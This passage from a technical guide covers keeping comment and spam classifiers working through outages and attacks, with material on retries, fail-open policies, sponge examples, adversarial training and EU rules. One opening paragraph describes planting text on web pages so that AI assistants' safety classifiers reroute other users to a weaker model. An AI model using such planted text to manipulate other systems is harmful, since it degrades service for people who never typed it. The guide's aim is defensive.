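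OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors send high-risk cybersecurity traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The monitors may sometimes flag legitimate work, and users can regain access by verifying their identity.

The fallback model needs its own safeguards, since the requests it receives include the ones most likely to be harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that Opus 4.8 may also block a rerouted request. The classifiers also check files and web search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. In principle, someone could plant such text on a web page to make other people's assistants switch to a weaker model.

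## When the classifier is slow, overloaded or down

A cascade or a review queue takes over when the classifier's score leaves a comment's label uncertain. Sometimes there is no score, because the classifier has crashed or is too overloaded to respond in time. The site then needs rules for how long to wait, whether to retry and what to do with the comment in the meantime.

Suppose three programs handle each comment before the classifier does. The page in the user's browser sends the comment to a web server, the web server passes it to a moderation service, and the moderation service cleans up the text and sends it to the classifier for a score.

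### Deadlines

A deadline limits how long one program waits for another. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article from Amazon Web Services, describes how Amazon's engineers set one. They first choose what share of healthy requests they are willing to let time out. If that share is 0.1%, they set the deadline at the time within which 99.9% of requests normally finish. On the comment site, this would cause about 100 needless timeouts a day.

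If normal response times vary little, such a deadline is barely longer than the typical response time. A slight slowdown could then make nearly every request time out and start again, so AWS recommends adding some padding to the deadline.

A very long deadline is also dangerous. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, gives the example of servers that can work on 1,000 requests at once. They receive 1,000 requests a second and finish each in 0.1 seconds, so only about 100 are in progress at a time. Then a fault makes 5% of requests, or 50 a second, hang until their deadline. If the deadline is 100 seconds, 5,000 hanging requests would build up, far more than the servers can hold, and only about 20% of all traffic would be handled. With a one-second deadline, only 50 requests would be hanging at a time, and the other 95% of traffic would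 go through normally.

Each program should also pass the remaining time limit to the next one. If the web server allows two seconds for the whole check and uses 0.3 of them, it should give the moderation service 1.7. If the moderation service uses 0.5, the classifier gets 1.2. If a comment has already waited 1.5 seconds in the classifier's queue, the classifier can discard it without scoring it because its time has run out. If the moderation service gave every request a fresh five seconds instead, an overloaded classifier would keep computing scores after the web server had stopped waiting for them.

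### Circuit breakers and load shedding

The moderation service can use a circuit breaker, which is software that stops sending comments to the classifier when too many recent requests have failed. It lets an occasional request through as a test and returns to normal when the tests succeed. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends a circuit breaker for a service that keeps failing under high load. This also helps users, because the site can apply its fallback immediately instead of making them wait for the deadline.

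A circuit breaker blocks either all requests or none. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a more gradual method, in which each sender compares the number of requests it has made in the last two minutes with the number the server accepted. When the first number is more than twice the second, the sender starts rejecting some of its own requests before sending them, and it rejects a larger share as the gap grows.

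Requests that reach the classifier may still exceed its capacity. Load shedding means rejecting some of them early, with little computation, so that the server can finish the rest. Google's systems label each request with one of four levels of importance and reject the least important first. A comment site could give scoring new comments the highest level and rescoring old ones the lowest.

An overloaded service can do less work for each request before it starts rejecting any. Google Search searches a smaller part of its index when overloaded, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. A comment site could skip the second stage of its cascade and use the small model's label for every comment.

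Load shedding can also go wrong. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to shed load caused a cascading failure, where the failure of one part overloads others.

### Retries

When a request fails, the program that sent it can try again. This works well for a brief network fault, but if the classifier is overloaded, every retry adds to the load. The effect multiplies when several programs retry independently. If the browser page, the web server and the moderation service each make up to three attempts, the numbers are

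| Program | Requests it receives | Requests it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Browser page | 1 comment | 3 |
| Web server | 3 | 9 |
| Moderation service | 9 | 27 |

The comment site receives about 70 comments a minute, so with retries a failing classifier could get nearly 1,900 requests a minute. With *a* attempts at each of *n* layers, one comment can become *aⁿ* requests. Google's handbook has an example with four attempts at each of three layers, which makes 64 requests, and AWS has one with three attempts at each of five layers, which makes 243.

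Even one layer of retries can turn a small overload into a large one. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients retry a second later on top of the usual 10,100. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and so on.

The first remedy is to let only the program directly above the failure retry. If its retries fail, it signals the programs above it not to try again. This reduces the maximum from 27 requests to three. Google also limits retries to 10% of each sender's requests, so traffic in a severe overload grows to about 1.1 times its normal level instead of three times. A comment site would then send its failing classifier about 76 requests a minute.

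Programs whose requests fail at the same moment will overload the server again if they all retry after one second. The usual solution is to double the wait after each failure and add a random amount to it. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's client software does this by default and limits the total number of retries.

Amazon's engineers prefer to limit retries rather than use circuit breakers, because a circuit breaker adds a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can delay recovery. This objection is weaker for a comment filter with a simple fallback, such as publishing or holding comments without a score, because the fallback takes little code and is easy to test.

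### Failing open or failing closed

Once the deadline has passed and the retries have run out, the site must decide without a score. A system fails open if it lets the input through unchecked and fails closed if it holds the input back. Let p be the share of inputs that are harmful, m the cost of letting a harmful one through and f the cost of blocking a legitimate one. The expected costs per input are

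fail open: p · m

fail closed: (1 − p) · f

This is Chow's rule without a classifier score, so p is the same for every input. The table applies it to four cases. The costs are invented, except in the email row, which uses Fawcett's ratio of ten to one.

| Case | p | m | f | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject comments | 2% | 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Hold comments for an hour | 2% | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
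| Reject email | 50% | 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Withhold a bank chatbot's replies | 1% | 500 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.99 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the site can reverse its action. Rejecting a comment loses it, but holding it for an hour only delays it, so the harm of blocking an acceptable comment falls from 1 to 0.05 and failing closed becomes the better choice. The bank can easily send a reply late, but it can't take back bad advice once a customer has read it.

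Gmail had a reversible failure of this kind on Saturday 31 January 2009, when a fault in its malware filters sent some legitimate email to spam folders for two hours (Taylor, 2009, *This morning's spam filter issue*). By the next day, Google had moved the messages back to most people's inboxes, but that was too late for anyone who had needed them on Saturday morning.

One policy needn't cover every input. Suppose that new accounts write 20% of comments and 8% of theirs are abusive, while only 0.5% of other people's are. Using the costs in the second row, and assuming that the classifier makes no mistakes once it is back, the expected costs per comment are

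| | Publish | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 0.40 | 0.046 |
| Other accounts | 0.025 | 0.050 |

Holding only the comments from new accounts costs 0.029 per comment on average, compared with 0.049 for holding everything and 0.10 for publishing everything.

The value of p may also rise during an outage if abusers notice that the filter is down and post more. In the first row of the first table, rejecting comments becomes the better choice once more than about 17% are abusive. A site that fails open should therefore set a time limit after which somebody reconsiders that policy.

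### Publishing now and checking later

A middle course is to let the input through, mark it as unchecked and classify it when the classifier recovers. On the comment site, this would take four steps:

1. Publish the comment and store the status "unchecked" in a field of its own, not as a score of zero.
2. Add the comment to a queue of unchecked comments.
3. When the classifier is back, score the queue at a limited rate, with a lower priority than new comments.
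4. Hide any comment that scores above the threshold, and remove the "unchecked" status from the rest.

If a quarter of an abusive comment's harm occurs before the site hides it, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 per comment, about half the loss from holding every comment for an hour. If more than about half of the harm occurs before the site hides the comment, holding every comment has the lower expected loss.

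The amount of harm depends on how long the queue takes to clear. During an outage of just under five hours, the site would publish about 20,300 unchecked comments, about 400 of them abusive. If the classifier can score 100 comments a minute while 69 new ones arrive, clearing the queue takes about 11 hours. The site can reduce the harm by checking the most-read comments first. A label on unchecked comments also warns readers in the meantime.

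### The Gmail outage of January 2026

On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at a high rate from 13:02 to 17:55 UTC. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) attributes the failures to a temporary error in a component that analyses incoming messages. Google's preliminary report had said that the component was slow to respond. In either case, a retry mechanism built to handle such faults produced so much traffic that it overwhelmed several other systems for hours.

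Gmail kept delivering mail. Affected messages carried a banner warning that "Gmail hasn't scanned this message for spam, unverified senders, or harmful software". Some messages lacked their usual promotional or social labels, and some arrived late, generally by no more than ten minutes. Google reported no lost messages.

Monitoring software alerted engineers ten minutes after the failures began. They added computing capacity, including emergency capacity for an abuse-detection service. To reduce the load, they switched off some non-essential functions and one message-analysis feature. They also cut the number of retries and limited their rate at the top of the system, which quickly lowered the load and let the other systems recover.

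The outage outlasted its cause because an overloaded system often can't recover until traffic falls below normal. In an example from Google's handbook, a service that normally handles 10,000 requests a second crashes at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, traffic must fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can restart and stay up.

Some parts of Gmail seem to have degraded as planned. The system failed open, delivering the mail with a banner to tell users what it hadn't checked. This was probably the right choice, since people lose more from missing email than from seeing extra spam for a morning. But malware is far more harmful than ordinary spam, and a banner doesn't protect people who ignore it.

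The retry mechanism clearly did not work as planned. Google's promised repairs suggest other weaknesses as well:

- load shedding that takes account of how important each request is;
- deadlines that every part of the spam-checking system passes on and respects;
- retries that don't overwhelm the systems below;
- manual controls for redirecting or reducing traffic in an emergency;
- more memory and computing power for individual anti-abuse systems.

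Google's handbook already recommended the first three, but the company apparently hadn't fully applied them in this system. Deadlines and retry limits work only if every program on the path follows them.

Google also didn't mention rescanning messages received before the repair, though it said mistaken spam warnings might remain on them. When a warning stays on a harmless message permanently, people learn to ignore later warnings.

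### Azure's unfiltered replies

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs classifiers on users' prompts and on the language model's replies. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* says that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The *Content filtering overview* had the same rule as of April 2026. The service fails open and marks the reply as unchecked.

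The mark is easy to miss because an unfiltered reply arrives with status code 200, the usual sign of success, and the error message is in one of the reply's data fields. This field is named `content_filter_result` on the older page and `content_filter_results` on the newer one. According to the newer page, developers should check this field for errors.

*Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a user's post from January 2025, contains an example of such a reply. The user had created a list of blocked words, which worked on prompts but not on replies. The error was in the field with the singular name and the field with the plural name was empty, so a program that checked only the plural field would have found nothing wrong. According to the title, the error appeared every time, so the cause may have been a lasting fault or a wrong setting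 rather than an overload.

Failing open may suit a writing assistant, but it is probably the wrong choice for the bank's chatbot. The bank can make its own system fail closed by withholding any reply that carries the error. It would have to give up streaming (showing each part of a reply as soon as it is ready), because a customer might read the first part before the error arrived. The bank should also count these errors, since a filter that fails on every reply needs repair.

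### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Some engineers argue that a system should have as few fallbacks as possible. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses them. He defines a fallback as a different mechanism for getting the same result, rather than another copy of the same mechanism.

His main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site around 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, but the database that stored them couldn't keep up. Engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If a cache failed, its web server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The direct queries locked up the database. The whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses around the world stopped because they relied on the same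 database. Without the fallback to direct queries, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

Gabrielson uses such cases to argue against fallbacks. They are hard to test, because the conditions that trigger them, such as many machines failing together, are hard to reproduce. They run so rarely that a bug can stay hidden for years, and by then the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. They can also add load when the system is least able to handle it. And the fallback is worse than the main mechanism, or the system would use it all the time. He would rather spend the effort making the main mechanism reliable.

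Engineers at DoorDash, a delivery company, take the opposite view. They recommend fallbacks because retries and healthy copies of a service can't help when the communication link itself has failed. AWS's own advice is mixed. In its guidance on degrading gracefully, AWS recommends circuit breakers and describes, for example, showing the rest of a page when one part is missing, but it also advises generally avoiding fallbacks.

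Using the fallback regularly is a practical answer to the objection about testing. Google tests its search servers beyond their rated capacity, and its handbook recommends keeping a few servers near overload so that the degraded mode is used regularly. Gabrielson accepts that some systems need a fallback and advises running it as often as possible. A comment site could treat a small random share of comments as if the classifier had timed out, and also run drills that break parts of the system on purpose.

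The objection about load applies only to some fallbacks. Publishing a comment unchecked takes less work than scoring it, and so does relying on a keyword rule that already runs on every comment. Sending every unscored comment to human reviewers is more like Amazon's database queries, because the 20,300 comments from an outage as long as Gmail's would take the site's ten reviewers four days, even if they did nothing else. A larger model that normally handles only 5% of comments would also be a poor fallback, because its traffic would suddenly rise twentyfold.

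A classifier team also has less freedom than Gabrielson assumes. It can remove a fallback from its code, but it still has to either publish or hold a comment that has no score. If nobody chooses which, the outcome may depend on the programming language's default value for a missing number.

### Inputs built to waste computing time

Attackers can also cause outages deliberately. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. Unlike an adversarial example, a sponge example doesn't need to change the predicted label.

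One method exploits the way software splits text into tokens. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens because the tokenizer's vocabulary contains several of its parts. With one typing error, the word becomes seven tokens, and the 16-character string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" becomes 16. A transformer compares each token with every token in the text, including itself, so the increase from four tokens to 16 raises the number of comparisons from 16 to 256, though the text is the same length.

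Shumailov and colleagues searched for such inputs with gradients or with a genetic algorithm, which requires only measurements of the model's response time. Sponge examples often made language models use 30 times as much time and energy. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to six seconds.

A comment classifier is probably less vulnerable than a translator. A translator runs its network for each token of output, so an attacker can slow it down by making it produce a long translation. Most classifiers run once and output a few numbers. The risk is greater when the site uses a large language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label.

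An attacker can slow down classifiers that save time on easy inputs. Some versions of BERT, for example, stop at an early layer if they are confident. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) showed that small changes to a text can cancel the time saved, and that training on such texts didn't solve the problem. A cascade has a similar weakness, since a comment that makes the small model unsure takes four times as long as one it handles alone, based on the times reported in *UCCI*.

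*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that finding sponge examples without access to the model can take a very long time, partly because the target gets slower as the search succeeds. However, Shumailov and colleagues found that sponge examples made for one model also work on others, so an attacker can search on a private copy of a similar model.

Shumailov and colleagues propose designing for the worst case and limiting the resources any one input can use. For a comment filter, this means limiting the number of tokens as well as characters. The site should split a comment that is too long into parts and score each one, or hold the comment. If it only cut off the excess, an abuser could put the insult after the cut.

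Sponge examples are more dangerous when the site fails open. If the filter publishes every comment that exceeds its deadline, an abuser can get a comment published by making it slow to score, and each retry runs the slow comment again. The moderation service can distinguish a slow comment from an outage by checking whether other comments are getting scores. If they are, the delay probably comes from the comment itself, and the site should hold it even if it would publish everything during an outage.

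## Testing the whole system before release

Before release, a team has to run its test inputs through the whole system, including the abstention rule and the reviewers, and count the errors in the final decisions. Testing the classifier alone would miss some of these errors. For example, the model may label a comment correctly, but if the score arrives after the deadline and the fallback is to publish, the site will publish a comment it should have blocked.

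### Two systems on 1,000 attacked comments

Suppose a team has 1,000 abusive comments that an attack has altered. System A labels all of them and makes 500 errors. System B sends 400 to reviewers and labels the other 600, making 90 errors. The reviewers get 20 wrong, so System B makes 110 errors in total and requires 400 reviews.

System B's selective risk is 90/600, or 15%, which leaves out the reviewers' time and mistakes. A stricter abstention rule might reduce it to 5% by withholding 900 comments, and the system could still be worse. With an error priced at 5 units and a review at 0.5, as in the example of Chow's rule, the costs are

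System A: 500 × 5 = 2,500

System B: 110 × 5 + 400 × 0.5 = 750

System B is cheaper unless a review costs more than (500 − 110)/400, or 0.975, times as much as an error.

Most comments are not attacks, however. Suppose that on 1,000 ordinary comments System A makes 12 errors, at a cost of 60. System B withholds 50 of them and makes 9 errors, including its reviewers' mistakes, at a cost of 45 + 25 = 70. If q is the share of comments that are attacks, the costs per 1,000 comments are

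System A: 60(1 − q) + 2,500q

System B: 70(1 − q) + 750q

They are equal when 10(1 − q) = 1,750q, so q is about 0.57%.

| Share of comments that are attacks | System A: cost per 1,000 | System B: cost per 1,000 | System B: reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62 | 71 | 5,035 |
| 0.9% | 82 | 76 | 5,315 |
| 5% | 182 | 104 | 6,750 |

The break-even share depends heavily on the weight given to each type of error. If the three errors that System B avoids on ordinary comments were all false alarms with a weight of 1 each, the break-even share would rise to about 1.2%, and System A would have the lower weighted error total at 0.9%. A team that doesn't know how common attacks will be should report the break-even share along with the test result.

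The last column shows a problem that the prices leave out. The site's ten reviewers can handle 5,000 comments a day, so at 0.9% the backlog grows by 315 a day. The reviewers' 5% error rate came from a test in which they had time for every comment.

### Good parts can make a poor system

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested filters for text messages, including seven spam models that anyone can download. The best of the seven caught 70.9% of spam messages that used look-alike letters. A majority vote of all seven caught only 24.7%, because these letters fooled most of the models. A rule that needed fewer votes to flag a message caught 83.4%, though such rules also flag more legitimate messages.

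Salman and colleagues also tested finished products by sending messages from a new SIM card to phones running three messaging apps with built-in spam filters. The apps caught 78.5% to 89.6% of unaltered spam but only 40.4% to 42.7% of spam with look-alike letters.

Sending real messages also ruled out one attack, which uses hidden control characters to change the order in which a phone displays the text. In offline tests, the attack reduced one model's detection rate from 99.7% to 17.9%, but the characters don't survive delivery over the phone network. A team that tested only the model might have spent weeks fixing a weakness that spammers couldn't use.

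### Degradation curves

A degradation curve shows how errors, coverage and delay change as conditions get steadily worse. Testing at a single attack strength or traffic level gives only one point on this curve. The horizontal axis might be the share of misspelled words, the age of the training data or the number of comments per minute. The curve resembles the risk-coverage curve, except that the team varies the difficulty of the inputs and keeps the threshold fixed.

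The table gives invented curves for two filters on the comment site. Errors are per 1,000 comments, and the wait is how long a new comment stays in the review queue after a week at that level.

| Words misspelled | Filter C: errors | Filter C: coverage | Filter C: wait | Filter D: errors | Filter D: coverage | Filter D: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 97% | under a day | 9 | 98% | under a day |
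| 10% | 15 | 96% | under a day | 10 | 98% | under a day |
| 20% | 19 | 95% | under a day | 12 | 98% | under a day |
| 30% | 24 | 94% | 1.4 days | 90 | 98% | under a day |
| 40% | 30 | 92% | 4.2 days | 210 | 98% | under a day |

Filter D makes fewer errors up to 20%, so a team that stopped testing there would choose it, but its errors rise sharply beyond that point. Its coverage stays the same throughout, which means it doesn't abstain more often as its errors increase.

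Filter C's errors rise gradually, but its delay rises sharply once the reviewers can't keep up. At 20% it withholds 5,000 comments a day, which is the most they can handle. At 30% it withholds 6,000, so 7,000 comments are waiting after a week. A team that plotted only errors would think that Filter C degrades gracefully at every level.

In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how accuracy changes as typos increase. They misspelled 10% of the words in a test set, then 20%, and so on, and compared several ways of turning words into numbers. Accuracy fell gradually with two widely used tokenizers, SentencePiece and BPE, and much more slowly with the researchers' own method, RETVec. RETVec's advantage reached 15% when a fifth of the words contained a typo. The researchers cite typo rates of 16% to 19% in search queries, so that level is realistic for hurried writers, though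 spammers misspell much more.

Artificial typos can differ from the ones people make, so Bursztein and colleagues also used a list of 109,000 common misspellings. The list covered only 55% of the words in their news texts, and they plotted results for this test only up to 50% of words misspelled.

Overload usually produces a sudden collapse. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random times at an average rate of λ a second, and one server can handle μ a second on average. The average time from arrival to answer is

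1 / (μ − λ)

If a server can score 100 comments a second, the average response time, including time in the queue, is 0.02 seconds at 50 comments a second, 0.1 seconds at 90 and a full second at 99. At 101, the queue grows by one comment every second while that load lasts. A load test at 90% of capacity would therefore give little warning of the delays at slightly higher loads. The team should keep increasing the load until deadlines expire and the fallback takes over, then reduce it and check that the system recovers.

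### Rules for release

A team that decides what counts as good enough after seeing the results can usually find a reason to release. It is safer to write the rules down first. The comment site might require that a new filter

1. gets at least 90% of cases right for each capability, such as negation, quoted insults and altered spelling;
2. still catches every serious failure that earlier versions caused and the team repaired;
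3. keeps its end-to-end cost below a set limit under an attack with a fixed budget, say 500 queries per comment;
4. meets a separate minimum against attacks that nobody used in training.

The first rule prevents a high average from hiding a capability the filter lacks, but it needs enough cases to be reliable. A filter that passes all of 20 independent cases could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%, since a filter with a 14% failure rate would pass all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). With 300 cases, the same calculation gives a failure rate of 1%. Cases from one template aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

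Teams can't apply the second rule to every old test case, because retraining nearly always makes a model fail some cases it used to pass. Dinan and colleagues' third retraining, for example, slightly lowered their model's score on messages from the second round. A team could forbid regressions on a short list of serious failures, such as threats it once published, and accept a drop of a point or two on other cases.

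The attack budget has to come before the results because almost any filter looks robust if the attack stops early. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests attacks on search models, which score how relevant a passage is to a query. The attack tried up to 256 edited versions at each step for up to 512 steps. With simple edits, such as swapped letters and repeated words, it succeeded against one model 99.7% of the time. Training that model on such edits lowered the success rate only to 94.8% but raised the average number of steps from 63 to 161. An attack limited to 50 steps would probably have made the trained model look far safer, while an unlimited one might have shown no improvement. Reporting the number of steps along with the success rate avoids both mistakes.

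The team should reserve a whole family of attacks for testing. If the classifier trains on inserted letters and the reserved attack deletes letters, a good score is weak evidence that the classifier can handle look-alike characters or added sentences. Once the team adjusts the classifier in response to the results, the reserved set becomes part of development, and the team needs a new one.

### Repair by adversarial training

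When a filter fails one of these rules, the usual repair is adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data and retrains the model. Xu and colleagues did this with single-word changes, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed almost the same.

Salman and colleagues tested how far such a repair carries over. They altered 10% of the spam messages in their training set and retrained a BERT spam filter. They trained one version on all nine of their attacks and another on only two, inserted characters and invisible characters. The table shows the percentage of spam each version caught.

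| Spam messages | Before retraining | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Invisible characters | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Changed spacing | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Training on two attacks worked nearly as well as training on all nine against the other attacks that inserted, deleted or swapped ordinary characters, with a gap of at most 2.3 points. The gap was 19.8 points for look-alike letters, which Salman and colleagues attribute to that attack's use of characters from other alphabets. They made all the altered test messages before retraining, so these figures don't show how the retrained filter would perform if an attacker searched for new alterations to fool it.

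Accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 99.33% to 98.93% with training on all nine attacks, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. Half of the test messages were spam, which makes this increase look less important than it is. If π is the share of messages that are spam,

precision = recall · π / (recall · π + false-positive rate · (1 − π))

With 5% spam, retraining would lower the filter's precision from 94.6% to 86.4%, so the share of flagged messages that are legitimate would rise from about one in 18 to one in seven. At the comment site's 2%, precision would fall from 87% to 71%. Under a release rule based on accuracy alone, the 0.4-point loss in accuracy would seem trivial.

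Tamber and colleagues found a larger gap between families of attacks. One of their models was a reranker, which orders search results by relevance. They attacked it with simple edits and by inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. An insertion counted as a success if the passage's score rose.

| Training | Simple edits: success (%) | Simple edits: average steps | Inserted sentence: success (%) | Search quality |
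|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 122 | 21.1 | 61.5 |
| With simple edits | 75.6 | 270 | 23.0 | 62.1 |
| With inserted text | 96.2 | 112 | 0.20 | 61.9 |
| Combined | 80.8 | 273 | 0.32 | 62.4 |

Training against one family of attacks didn't improve protection against the other and may have slightly weakened it. The combined method, which also used two kinds of gradient-based training, protected against both and slightly improved search quality. These are search models, so the figures don't transfer directly to a comment filter. But a commenter can surround an insult with friendly sentences, and a team that has trained its filter only against misspellings shouldn't assume that it can handle this tactic.

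The drop in performance on clean text can be larger. Dinan and colleagues' model lost about five points of F1 on Wikipedia comments, so each team has to measure the drop on its own traffic.

Some repairs need no retraining. Xu's *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers* describes a method that finds the words that most influence the prediction and has a language model replace them before the classifier labels the text. The replacement may remove a word that an attacker planted. The extra model adds delay, so this method also needs to be tested under load.

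### Encoders that tolerate altered spelling

Misspellings fool classifiers partly by splitting words into unfamiliar tokens. RETVec avoids this by working from characters, in three steps.

1. It converts each character to its Unicode number and writes that number as 24 binary digits. The letter "s" is number 115, or 1110011 with zeros filling the other places.
2. It puts up to 16 characters of a word side by side, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 digits.
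3. A small neural network turns the 384 digits into 256 numbers, which go to the classifier in place of the usual token.

The researchers trained the small network on words from 157 languages, each in several versions with up to four typos. They trained it to assign similar numbers to versions of the same word and dissimilar numbers to different words. "Stupid" and "st.upid" should therefore get similar numbers, so the classifier can treat them alike without having seen the dotted version.

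Bursztein and colleagues trained a small BERT model to sort news by topic, once with SentencePiece and once with RETVec, and ran three attacks that misspell words. The attacks cut accuracy from 89.8% to 25.8% with SentencePiece and from 93.7% to 51.7% with RETVec. The attack success rate was much lower with RETVec, but it was still 44.8%, compared with 71.3% for SentencePiece. When the researchers pretrained a full-sized BERT from the start, RETVec did slightly worse, averaging 79.1 on a set of standard language tasks, compared with 79.6 for SentencePiece.

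RETVec encodes one word at a time, so "s t u p i d" probably reaches the classifier as six separate letters. It doesn't protect against synonyms or added sentences either.

Google (2023) reported that RETVec improved the Gmail spam filter's detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised processors by 83%. The 38% is easy to misread as the rise in recall. In a test on Google's internal data, Bursztein and colleagues held the false-positive rate at 0.80% and found that recall rose by about 0.51 points, enough to catch 38% of the spam that the old version missed. This implies that the old version missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. That small gain is valuable at Gmail's scale. The two accounts may describe different versions of the filter, since the paper reports a 30% cut in response time and doesn't mention the other savings.

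### Breaking parts on purpose

Test texts exercise the model and the abstention rule, but they rarely trigger the fallbacks for outages. Fault injection does this by deliberately breaking a part of the system and checking what the rest does. The comment site might start with these faults:

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The classifier never answers | Apply the fallback at the deadline and mark the comment as unchecked |
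| The classifier returns a success code but no score | Treat the comment as unscored, not as scoring zero |
| Every score takes three seconds | Keep retries within their limit and discard requests whose time has run out |
| One comment is slow and the rest are normal | Hold that comment |
| The review queue is full | Apply the default for unreviewed comments and alert staff |

Each drill should also remove the fault and check that the backlog clears. A test that only checked whether retries worked would have missed the weakness behind Gmail's January outage.

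Fault injection covers only the faults somebody thought of, and mostly one at a time. Ten faults can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so it makes sense to test the pairs likely to occur together, such as a slow classifier and a surge of comments after an election.

### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the new filter scores live comments but the site acts only on the old filter's decisions, so the new filter's mistakes don't affect users. The team learns how the new filter handles current topics and slang, how many comments it would withhold, and how quickly it responds under real traffic.

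A shadow run also reduces the labeling needed to compare the old and new filters. When the two filters agree on a comment, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference in errors. Suppose they disagree on 900 of the day's 100,000 comments, and people who label those 900 side with the new filter on 560 and the old one on 340. The new filter made 220 fewer errors that day, and the other 99,100 comments didn't need labels. The total number of errors remains unknown, because both filters may be missing the same abuse.

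A shadow run can't show how people would respond to the new filter's decisions, because those decisions have no effect. People trying to evade the filter keep adapting to the old one. Reviewers don't see the comments that only the new filter would withhold, and users have none of its removals to appeal.

### Release to a small share of users

In a staged release, the new filter acts on a small share of accounts at first, perhaps 1%, and then on more if nothing goes wrong. This is the first test with real consequences, so it can show whether users appeal or complain and whether reviewers struggle with a new kind of case. It also limits the harm from a bad filter to the accounts in the trial.

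One percent of the comment site's traffic is 1,000 comments a day, of which about 20 are abusive. If recall fell from 90% to 80%, the expected number of misses would rise from two a day to four, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a week it would rise from 14 to 28, and chance would usually move a count of 14 by only three or four. A fall from 90% to 88% would still be too small to detect after a week. Someone would have to check a sample of the published comments to detect even the larger fall.

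A small release also can't show how the system behaves under full load, because the new filter receives a hundredth of the traffic. Determined evaders may not notice the new filter, or bother to evade it, until it reaches most accounts. The site should therefore keep the old filter ready to take over at every stage and test switching back to it before the switch is needed.

### What European law requires

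The EU's AI Act will legally require some classifiers to be robust. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Their instructions must state their accuracy and how the developer measured it. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples.

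Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows developers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but it does not generally require a backup plan. It also sets no minimum accuracy under attack and no attack budget.

Most spam and comment filters probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main areas in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, include recruitment, education, credit, law enforcement and migration. The text of the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers systems that classify emergency calls, while its entry on creditworthiness exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. A classifier that sorts job applications would normally be covered. Adding a human reviewer may not change that, because the Commission's draft guidelines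 take into account how much the system influences the decision, even if a person formally makes it, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

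Developers still lack an official test for "appropriate" robustness. Systems that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards will be presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared. That standard covers quality management, and the rest are still in development.

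## Measuring the system after release

Before release, a team knows the correct label of every test text. After release, most comments the system handles go unlabeled, and the labeled ones aren't typical. On the comment site, moderators see the filter's false alarms every day but rarely see its misses.

User reports fill only part of this gap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest, 2026) explains why the company doesn't rely on them. People under-report many harms, some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare violations produce too few reports to reveal a trend. Reports also come late, after people have read the comment. Appeals come only from people whose posts the site removed, and YouTube's figures for 2020 showed that few of them appeal.

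### Auditing a random sample

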